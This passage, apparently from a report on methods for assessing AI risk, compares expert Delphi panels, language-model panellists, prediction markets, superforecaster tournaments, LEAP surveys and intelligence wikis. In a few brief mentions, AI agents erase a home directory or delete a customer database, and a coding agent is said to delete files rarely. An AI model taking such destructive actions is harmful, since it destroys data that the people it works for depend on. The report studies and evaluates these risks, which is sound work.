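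It is also unclear how much of the harm AI would have to cause for it to count. In a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the results, Vasco Grilo asked how different the probabilities would be if they covered all sources of risk. If a panellist would give fraud the same chance of costing $100 billion with or without AI, readers can learn little about AI from the answer.

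### Learning or conformity

Delphi's rounds are designed to bring opinions together, and organisers can then interpret the result as consensus, as Daye (2018) notes. Panellists might move towards the group because they learned something from its arguments, or because they felt uncomfortable disagreeing.

Saeri and colleagues report how closely their panel agreed at the end, but not how far the answers moved between rounds. For the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to be exactly on it. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The rule may explain some of this gap, because a median at the top of the scale means that at least half the panel chose that exact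 answer, while a median in the middle doesn't guarantee this. However, the 90% condition is harder to meet at the top of the scale, where only two answers are within a point of the median.

The panel had no consensus rule for severity, and panellists still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. The data is public, so other researchers could measure how much each person's answers changed. Small changes would be hard to interpret because the survey form came pre-filled with people's earlier answers, and keeping them took the least effort.

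Even when the truth is known, better individual scores after feedback don't prove that people learned anything about the question. The three people in the backup example estimated that 20%, 50% and 65% of users had backups, when the true share was 40%. Suppose each sees the group's average of 45% and moves halfway towards it. Their average individual squared error falls from 375 to 112.5 without their learning anything about backups, and the group's average is still 45%.

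The best evidence for the IDEA protocol comes from a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, where Hanea and colleagues used it with 150 participants and 155 questions over four years. Most participants who changed their minds had better Brier scores after the discussion, but some of that improvement could have come from drifting towards the group, and no control group answered twice without talking. Participants who commented more and shared more sources had better scores, which fits with learning but could also mean that diligent people forecast better anyway. Participants became more confident after discussion, but the more confident ones were not reliably more accurate.

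In a study that Lorenz and Fritz examined, cybersecurity experts moved towards their panel's average, and one measure of the spread between them fell from 0.73 to 0.55. They rarely mentioned the average in their written reasons. That looks more like conformity than learning, although people don't always write down what persuaded them.

A better test would randomly assign experts to see nothing, only the group's numbers, or only its reasons, and then ask them again. If the average answer became more accurate only among experts who saw the reasons, that would be good evidence of learning. Earlier research cited by Hanea and colleagues suggests that it is the reasons that help.

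### Who joins a panel

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts by emailing people from a database they had compiled, asking participants to nominate colleagues (snowball sampling), posting a public form on which experts could nominate themselves, and approaching people through professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited through the first two channels, 163 finished the study, so at least 51 of the 214 who finished came through the other two.

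People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. This matters because only 20% of the invited experts took part. If they put the probability of some catastrophe at 20%, and the rest would have said 5%, the average for everyone invited would be 8%, below the 10% threshold in the study's main result.

Snowball sampling makes correlated error more likely, because people tend to nominate colleagues who read the same papers and share the same assumptions. The 272 panellists' estimates may therefore be only as informative as those of a much smaller panel of independent estimators. The published 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, doesn't account for errors that the whole panel shares.

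Panellists rated severity only for risks they said they had expertise in, so each risk had a different set of raters, from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. This could distort the ranking, because the people who chose to rate environmental harm may be more alarmed about their subject than others are about theirs. If all raters overstated severity equally, every score would be higher but the ranking would stay the same. The five highest average severities are also within 0.05 points of one another, so their order means very little.

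Panellists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions to qualify. These criteria are reasonable tests of knowledge but poor tests of forecasting skill. Cooke wrote in *Resources* that how well experts forecast doesn't correlate with their citations or status. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panellists may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a track record, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

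### What experts are good for

Rae and Alexander reviewed evidence from several fields on whether experts can judge the risk of major accidents. They concluded that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight, but only where the causes are local and well understood. The evidence for this is thin. They cite a review of eight studies comparing experts with lay people, none of which measured whose risk estimates were more accurate. In another study, insurance underwriters were only marginally better than lay people at some judgements of risk, even though the questions resembled their daily work.

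By this standard, security engineers should be good at explaining why an agent erased a home directory and whether a given safeguard would have stopped it. Nobody has a comparable understanding of how AI might centralise political power by 2030. A panel's answer about political power is still useful as a record of informed opinion, but it deserves much less confidence than an answer about the erased directory.

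Experts can also see confidential evidence. Rae and Alexander doubt that this helps much with major accidents, but AI may be different, because developers hold usage logs and unpublished test results. Panel members can sign a confidentiality agreement to see such material, but an open crowd can't. However, most of the people who already know it work for the companies they would be judging. Only nine of the Delphi panellists reported working at frontier AI companies, which limited both this conflict of interest and the panel's inside knowledge. Saeri and colleagues report that the study's funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the study's design but had no influence on the analysis.

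Panels also make it easier to give everyone the same definitions. All the Delphi panellists saw the same descriptions of risks and levels of harm, and six people had tested the survey beforehand while thinking aloud. Even so, panellists disagreed about whether the "AI welfare" category covered harm to AI systems or to humans. The severity scale listed only harms to people, property, institutions and the environment. Saeri and colleagues left the AI welfare ratings out of their main charts. A shared list of categories can also omit risks that the profession has overlooked, and panellists can't rate a risk that isn't on the list.

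The main practical drawbacks of expert panels are that they are expensive and slow. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. An American assessment of five nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and took years. The AI study appeared about nine months after its first round, so its panellists judged the risks before seeing any models released in 2026.

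### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz tried to avoid these costs by replacing the experts with language models. They wanted estimates for risk models, which break a danger down into parts such as the chance that an attacker finds a flaw and the amount a victim pays. They gave one model five roles, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and had each write an estimate with reasons. Another instance of the model summarised the answers without attributing them, and the five then revised their estimates.

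Most of these quantities have no known answer, so the first test used ones that do. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, estimated how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the other agents' results. Their typical errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation between the estimates and the true rates became negative on two of the three benchmarks. Restoring the agents' names produced most of the improvement. The models evidently had information about which AI systems were stronger, but estimating how often criminals will attack hospitals is a very different task.

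The second test compared the models with human panels. In one study, two groups of experts had estimated the chance that an attacker with an AI assistant could develop working malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by only 5.0 points, and therefore from the second group's by at least 11.6 points. Nobody knows which group was right, so GPT-5.1's agreement with the first group doesn't show that its estimates were accurate.

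In a study of ransomware, the models came close to the human experts on probabilities but not on counts, such as the number of attackers. They also gave much lower ransom estimates. Most of the simulated panellists had multiplied the briefing's typical payment of $550,000 by its 30% chance that a victim pays. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. The correction was reasonable, but they looked for the mistake because the answers disagreed with the humans'. If researchers investigate only disagreements, agreement will tend to rise even when the humans are wrong.

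When the models repeated an older study of ice sheets, their estimates of sea-level rise for 2050 under high warming were about half the human experts'. Unlike human panels, the models could also answer again with little effort. After Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations to the briefing, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11% to 28%.

Simulated panels are especially prone to false consensus. In the ransomware study, the answers one model gave in different roles differed by 2.4 points in the first round but by only 0.5 after feedback. The answers different models gave in the same role differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from disagreement between models, because the procedure produces most of the agreement among a single model's roles.

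## The forecasting record of crowds, analysts and experts

Geopolitical forecasts can usually be checked against outcomes, unlike many expert answers to questions about AI risk. From 2010 to 2020, the US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network, where employees bought and sold shares in events such as a North Korean nuclear test. They traded with points instead of money, and a share earned points only if the event happened, so its price worked as a probability. About 4,300 employees made 190,000 forecasts, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

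### A market against written reports

In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner published the closest test of this crowd against small teams of specialists. They used 41 intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014, each giving the agreed view of leading analysts from several agencies. The analysts stated their forecasts in words, for example that a clash between two militias was a real possibility. Stastny and Lehner posted 99 of these forecasts as questions on the market and set precise conditions for 71 of them, such as a minimum number of deaths by a given date.

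To score the reports, Stastny and Lehner needed numerical probabilities, so they recruited five experienced analysts as readers, with one to four working on each question. Each reader wrote down a personal probability, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied. The reader then adjusted that estimate for events since the report came out and gave an updated personal probability. Stastny and Lehner compared the readers' estimates with the market price on the day the reader answered.

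| Forecast | Average distance from the outcome |
|---|---|
| Market price | 30.2 points |
| Reader's own forecast, before reading | 37.1 points |
| Report, as the reader understood it | 41.6 points |
| Report, adjusted for later events | 39.4 points |

The market's newer information probably explains little of its lead over the reports. Adjusting for later events reduced the 11-point lead by only about 2 points. The lead was also smaller on questions posted long after the report, although it should have been larger there if newer information were the cause.

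Neither source was well calibrated, meaning that events didn't happen as often as the probabilities implied. Of the events that the reports seemed to put at 60% to 80%, only 8 of 24 happened, compared with 4 of 15 for the market. The reports were also hard to interpret. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, two readers of the same report inferred probabilities at least 50 percentage points apart.

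The psychologist David Mandel objected in 2019 that the readers could not have put their own forecasts out of mind so soon after writing them down. Readers' own probabilities correlated at 0.52 with the ones they found in the reports. Across the five readers, the accuracy of their own forecasts correlated at 0.98 with the accuracy of their readings. If Mandel was right, the study had mostly compared the market with five individual analysts.

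Those analysts' own forecasts, made before they read the reports, had an average Brier score of 0.194, not significantly different from the market's. Their readings of the reports scored 0.252, about what someone gets by answering 50% every time. After reading the reports and updating their own forecasts, they were marginally more accurate than the market.

In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that two forecasts of the same events will correlate even without bias. Someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a weather site's predictions will have two similar lists, because both are higher in summer. For a baseline, they compared one reader's forecasts with a different reader's readings, which the first reader's opinions couldn't have influenced. That correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43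 when the forecasts and readings came from the same reader. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two sets of numbers have in common, so bias would account for roughly 0.43² − 0.26², or 12%, of the variation in the readings.

This answers Mandel's point about the 0.52 correlation, though the 12% is very rough. Correlations within individual readers ranged from 0.15 to 0.73, and two of the five were based on fewer than 30 questions. Lehner and Stastny also argued that they had set out to measure the reports as readers understood them, and that a report that uses "fair chance" may not reflect a specific probability. That seems reasonable, since policymakers see the words and not the writers' private beliefs.

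But their reply doesn't explain why analysts working alone came close to matching the market. The study supports the claim that the market gave better probabilities than experienced readers could extract from the reports, but it doesn't show that the analysts who wrote the reports had worse judgement than the crowd, or that pooling made the market better. Some of the gain may have come simply from asking people for a number. Mandel also pointed out that market participants chose their own questions and got regular feedback on their accuracy, while analysts writing reports usually had neither advantage. He proposed a test that would give the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way.

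Prose about AI is also hard to translate into probabilities. OpenAI's statement that its coding agent deletes files "extremely rarely" could mean one session in ten thousand to one reader and one in ten million to another, so nobody could score its accuracy.

### The public crowd that beat the analysts' market

Between 2010 and 2015, the agencies' research arm, IARPA, also funded a tournament between teams of academics, in which Hanea and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It recruited members of the public and used prediction polls, in which people state probabilities directly instead of trading shares. Samotin and colleagues report that the tournament's forecasts were more accurate than the classified market's, even though the market's participants could see secret intelligence.

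The Good Judgment Project was open to the public, and its researchers trained forecasters to start from base rates, or how often similar events have happened before. They put forecasters in teams, identified the most accurate as superforecasters and gave their answers more weight. The comparison with the classified market therefore varies four things at once: the participants, their training, how they answered and how their answers were combined.

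According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the project's researchers randomly assigned forecasters to polls or markets, and the best polls, with the best methods of combining answers, were often at least as accurate as the markets. The lead over the classified market may therefore be partly due to how forecasters were polled and how their answers were combined. The selection of forecasters also mattered. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

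This evidence does not support replacing experts with an open vote of volunteers. A website that lets anyone rate AI incidents, without training them, giving them feedback or tracking their accuracy, has little in common with the Good Judgment Project beyond having many participants.

### Why the agencies didn't use the forecasts

The market attracted few users despite its better accuracy. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. No agency would take it over as a permanent service, and its funding ran out in 2020.

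Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor, about what had gone wrong. Sixty percent gave reasons to do with bureaucratic politics. Analysts gained nothing professionally by citing the market, and some may have feared a permanent record of their mistakes. A market gives a junior analyst's forecast the same standing as a senior one's, which threatens people who have built a career on being the expert.

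Fifty-six percent of interviewees said decision-makers lacked interest. One thought that most important choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another said forecasting tools were meant to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Forty-eight percent thought people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned that the platforms were hard to use, and another 8% that their methods were opaque.

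These percentages describe the opinions of a small group, many of whom the researchers knew from earlier forecasting projects. The researchers also counted an answer under a heading if even one of them thought it belonged there. Still, the complaints suggest that scores miss a benefit of written reports, which, unlike market prices, explain why an event might happen. In Stastny and Lehner's study, readers moved their own forecasts away from a report's conclusion 37 times, and 32 of those changes were improvements. They had apparently learned from the report's explanation of causes while rejecting its forecast.

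Sixty percent of the interviewees favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents worried that analysts would treat this as a formality. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule for its expert panels but would probably face the same resistance.

### The existential risk tournament

The best direct comparison of experts and superforecasters on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

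Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecast.

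The median was still too low on AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
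| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the Olympiad forecasts are scored as yes-or-no predictions, 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and 8.6% gets 0.84. Both are very poor scores, and averaging couldn't correct errors that nearly everyone shared. The four failures are also related, because all four results depended on how fast language models would improve, and someone who got that wrong would probably get all four wrong.

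The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI but further off on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the specialists expected more progress in their own subject than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their better AI forecasts are therefore only modest evidence of insight into AI.

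The typical individual also did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median was slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this was weak, and it did not beat trend extrapolation. The questions suited these rules, since many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Even so, anyone who pays for a crowd or a panel should check whether its forecasts beat trend extrapolation.

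Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks. People who thought AI might well cause human extinction by 2100 did about as well at short-run forecasting as people who thought this very unlikely. Worried and unworried participants gave similar answers to many of the short-run questions, so the outcomes could hardly favour either side, and the similar accuracy does not show that the two views are equally reasonable. A short-run question is informative about long-run risk only if the two sides expect different answers to it. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

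### How forecasts of AI have done since 2025

More recent forecasts have had mixed results, which seem to have depended a good deal on who took part. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Most found it through the Digest's newsletter or posts on X. Half expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. The research group Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

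| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human experts' score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
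| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While people were answering, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The group that answered before this was about 30% too low, and the group that answered after it was about 10% too high, so combining them cancelled much of the error. The OSWorld result is also less reliable than it looks, because OSWorld's designers changed most of the tasks partway through the year.

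Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. The average over the seven questions in the table was 77%, close to the intended 80%. However, fewer than half the respondents gave ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, though the median respondent gave that only a 30% chance. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. Forecasting a company's ratings partly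 means predicting how the company will choose to describe itself, including which categories it will keep.

By late 2026, forecasts from several other groups looked too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, that AI experts had done better, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize standard until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd, who had publicly argued that progress would be fast, had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

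Several of the forecasts Todd checked come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. LEAP includes over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Todd, a panel member, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most members' forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most members expected AI to have an 80% success rate by the end of 2026 on software tasks that take a person three hours, and it reached that rate in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

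Experts on the panel also gave AI a 60% chance of substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published a solution within about a year, which few of them had probably expected.

In early 2025, a group of newsletter readers forecast higher FrontierMath scores than most of LEAP's experts and superforecasters did months later, even though the LEAP forecasts were for a date a year further on. The readers may have followed AI more closely, or they may expect rapid progress in any year and happened to be right in 2025. Among the readers, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. Despite their unusual optimism, the readers forecast only about half the actual revenue.

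Todd attributes his own errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a small step, when the score had doubled and might keep doubling, to 8% and then 16%.

Interim reviews like Todd's tend to exaggerate how much people underestimated progress, because a forecast for December can be proved too low in July but can't be proved too high until December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, for example, may turn out to be too high. But this bias can't explain a score of 94% where most people expected less than 32%.

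### LEAP questions that nobody can score yet

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

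The experts may know more about how such accidents could happen. The public may be right that warnings about new technology usually prove exaggerated, or may have paid less attention to AI. In the XPT, educated members of the public forecast much worse than experts. That is a reason to lean towards the experts, but the result comes from questions about short-run trends, not accidents over 25 years.

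Whether or not such an event happens by 2050, the result will be only weak evidence about which group had better judgement. The experts gave the event 1.8 times the probability the public did, while the public gave 1.7 times the experts' probability to it not happening. A judge would also have to decide whether an event counts as AI-driven, which is already difficult for much smaller incidents. For example, if an AI system misreads a sensor, an operator ignores an alarm and a hospital loses power, people could reasonably disagree about the cause.

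Expert panels disagree about how likely AI is to cause major harm. LEAP's experts and its superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that a major harm event, if one ever happens, will come by 2031. For the experts, that implies roughly a 15% chance of such an event by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25), though multiplying medians is only approximate. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years from dangerous AI capabilities alone. Its threshold was the same $100 billion in losses but over a million deaths instead of 50. The Delphi figure is an average, which a few very worried panellists can pull up, and the two surveys worded their questions differently. Still, consulting only one of these panels would give a misleading sense of what experts think.

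LEAP's experts gave much lower probabilities to larger disasters. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, their median forecast was 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

A question's exact wording also affects which events count. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

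An earlier LEAP question caused a more serious misunderstanding. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would say in 2030 that each one best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

Readers objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" could answer 23%, but so could one who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. A scenario can also be the closest match without everything in its description having come true. The institute corrected its report to give the figure as a predicted share of panellists.

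Asking the question this way made sense because nobody can measure exactly whether AI progress has been "rapid", but the institute can count votes. The drawback is that the forecasts are then partly about the panel's future opinions, which may contain the same errors as its present ones.

### A million forecasts, and the puzzle of technology

In October 2026, Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues published the largest study of crowd forecasts so far, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money, and from Manifold and Metaculus, where they don't. The forecasts covered ten years and 12 subjects. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

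That result is impressive, but being well calibrated is easier than knowing what will happen. If 30% of all questions end in "yes", someone who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about any particular event. The study's apparent preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports that the crowds were well calibrated even long before the outcome. Gilead told Globes, in *The Researcher Who Examined a Million Bets* (2026), that forecasts were nonetheless less accurate for more distant events. These findings are compatible because a crowd that knows little can stay calibrated by keeping close to the base rate. The researchers also found that the forecasts were more accurate than coin-tossing and other benchmarks.

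The overall figure provides little information about AI in particular. Gilead said that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics, which leaves roughly 200,000 on all other topics. He also warned, when discussing Israeli elections, that traders can manipulate prices more easily in small markets. A market on how many incidents an AI database will record next month would probably be even smaller than the election markets.

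The crowds were less reliable on some of the subjects that matter most. *Study from Tel Aviv University* (Blizovsky, 2026) found that they overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. In the intelligence agencies' market, too, fewer geopolitical events happened than prices implied. But the overestimates for technology seem to contradict the evidence that forecasters underestimated AI.

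One possible answer is that "technology" includes much more than AI. Suppose a market gives a 40% chance of "yes" to each of 1,000 technology questions, 100 of them about AI. If 60 of the AI questions and 270 of the other 900 end in "yes", the market has underestimated AI but overestimated technology as a whole, where 33% of the events happened. This kind of split appeared in the existential risk tournament, where the same people expected too little of AI and too much of hydrogen and carbon capture.

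The kind of question probably also matters. Prediction markets often ask whether something will happen by a deadline, such as whether a company will launch a product by June. Products are often late, and people may find a launch easier to imagine than another month without one. Questions about benchmark scores ask how far a trend will continue, and AI's trend has been unusually steep. A forecaster could overestimate the chance of an on-time launch and underestimate future benchmark scores for the same reason, by trusting a vivid impression over the base rate or the growth rate. Gilead's team could test this by separating AI questions from other technology questions, and deadline questions from trend questions.

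If this explanation is right, forecasts about AI incidents will need different corrections depending on the question. A crowd may overestimate the chance that an AI agent will shut down a power grid by December, and underestimate how many lost databases people will report next year if the use of agents keeps growing quickly. Both predictions about crowd error are based on forecasts about other subjects, and could be confirmed only by scoring a set of forecasts about AI incidents.

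## Wikis and other methods in which contributors see one another's work

Joint drafting suits accounts of individual AI incidents, such as an agent deleting a database, because they have to be written as text, unlike a forecast of how many such deletions will happen next year, which can be a single number. But it also means that most contributors have read somebody else's conclusion before they reach their own.

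### How a shared text differs from an average

Suppose five volunteers write a wiki page about a company whose customer database disappeared while an AI agent was working on it. The first writes that the agent deleted it. The second adds the company's statement, the third finds the agent's command log, and the fourth corrects the date. Each fact stays on the page for later editors to build on, whereas averaging five people's probability estimates would leave out evidence such as the command log.

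The fifth volunteer suspects that a faulty maintenance script deleted the database and adds a sentence saying so. The first volunteer removes it as speculation. If the five had instead separately written down the probability that the agent was responsible, they might have answered 95%, 90%, 90%, 85% and 20%. The average is 76%, and readers could see from the list that one person strongly disagreed, which they can't see from the finished page.

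The three editors in the middle had also read that the agent was to blame before they looked at any evidence. If the first volunteer was wrong, these editors are likely to be wrong in the same way. This raises ρ in the error formula for averages, so each additional editor corrects less.

### Wikis in US intelligence

Andrus (2005), a CIA officer, made the best-known argument for letting analysts write this way in *Toward a Complex Adaptive Intelligence Community*. Andrus thought events were moving too fast for the agencies to keep up by reorganising, and wanted officers to share what they knew directly, on a wiki and personal blogs, without waiting for a manager to assign the work. Both would run on a secret government network that embassies and military commands could also use. Andrus expected the system's value to grow with the square of the number of links people made in it, such as a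 link from an analyst's comment to the satellite image behind it.

Andrus wanted blogs as well as a wiki because Wikipedia's editors quickly delete opinions. That was a strength in an encyclopedia, but much of the agencies' ability to correct their own mistakes came from officers' personal opinions, which had almost no official outlet. Andrus therefore proposed keeping facts in the wiki and arguments in the blogs. There was little evidence that this would work. Andrus pointed out that Wikipedia had over a million entries and the *Encyclopedia Britannica* about 65,000, which shows that volunteers will write a great deal. Andrus also called Wikipedia authoritative and free of bias, but cited no test of either claim.

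The agencies launched their own wiki, Intellipedia, in 2006. In *New Tools for Collaboration*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Treverton found that the people who used Intellipedia and other cross-agency tools were mostly enthusiasts. The most widely used tool was instant messaging between colleagues in the same agency. In the full report, published under the same title by the IBM Center for The Business of Government, Intellipedia comes across as a handy reference work that officers could keep up to date. Intellipedia's managers regretted that its resemblance to Wikipedia discouraged people from using it for original analysis.

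Some early users had hoped to replace the routine that one blogger summed up as "collect traffic, write paper, publish, repeat", but it survived. Schroeder (2011) also concluded that Intellipedia had not fundamentally changed the agencies' reliance on finished reports. The CSIS study suggests that this was partly because senior managers did little to push the new tools. Analysts could improve a wiki page, but the report was still the product that counted, and a single office assigned, wrote and checked the report on each topic.

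These accounts cover who used Intellipedia and for what. None of them compares the accuracy of Intellipedia pages with that of ordinary reports on the same questions, which would require checking both against outcomes.

### Fifteen estimates from Mercyhurst

Students at Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania used wikis for original analysis. *A Wiki Is Like A Room And Other Lessons Learned* (Wheaton, 2008) describes 15 large projects they completed in about a year for clients in national security, law enforcement and business. Each project produced an estimate, meaning a judgement about something uncertain, with short key findings at the top, longer reports beneath and a source for nearly every fact. For the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the US government, 26 students spent ten weeks studying the effects of disease on American interests. They wrote more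 than 1,000 pages covering every country, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Intelligence Council Sponsors Wiki on Global Disease*.

Wheaton surveyed the 12 clients, and 11 replied. All of them rated the wiki format 4 or 5 out of 5, and all wanted a wiki with the option to print it. The strength they chose most often, at 82%, was being able to trace a document's whole history and the discussion about it. The most common complaint, from 45%, was that a wiki feels temporary.

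These figures measure satisfaction, and the clients may have been satisfied with something other than the wiki. Wheaton notes that they couldn't fully separate the format from the content, and that Mercyhurst taught the same layered structure for printed reports. Wheaton also thought that wikis made the analysis better and more nuanced, but based this on experience rather than a trial. *And The Survey Says!* (2008) describes its separate survey of the analysts as informal and nowhere near a controlled experiment. *A Few Comparisons* (Wheaton, 2008) reports an impression that clients preferred the wikis to other products, but warns that this may reflect the author's own biases.

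None of this tested accuracy. Nobody compared the 15 estimates with what later happened, or gave the same questions to a second group of students working without a wiki. The disease project would be a good one to check first, because it looked 10 to 15 years ahead from no later than early 2008, and that period has ended and included the COVID-19 pandemic.

### A trial of competing drafts

The closest thing to a proper trial among analysts tested a method designed partly to avoid the faults of wikis. In 2016 IARPA, the agency that had funded the forecasting tournament, asked for systems that would use crowds to improve analysts' reasoning. One of the four teams it chose was the SWARM project at the University of Melbourne, whose members doubted that a crowd could write a good analysis by editing a single page. Pursuit's *Crowdsourcing security intelligence* (2018) explains that the longer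 and more complex an argument is, the harder it is for a crowd to keep it coherent this way.

They also thought that when an analyst circulates a single draft, colleagues suggest improvements to it and may never ask whether a different approach would have been better. On the SWARM platform, any member can post a complete draft. The others rate the drafts, the best-rated rise to the top, and the group develops one into the final report, borrowing good ideas from the rest. The designers call this "contending analyses". Members use pseudonyms, and those who don't want to write a whole report can comment, find sources or edit.

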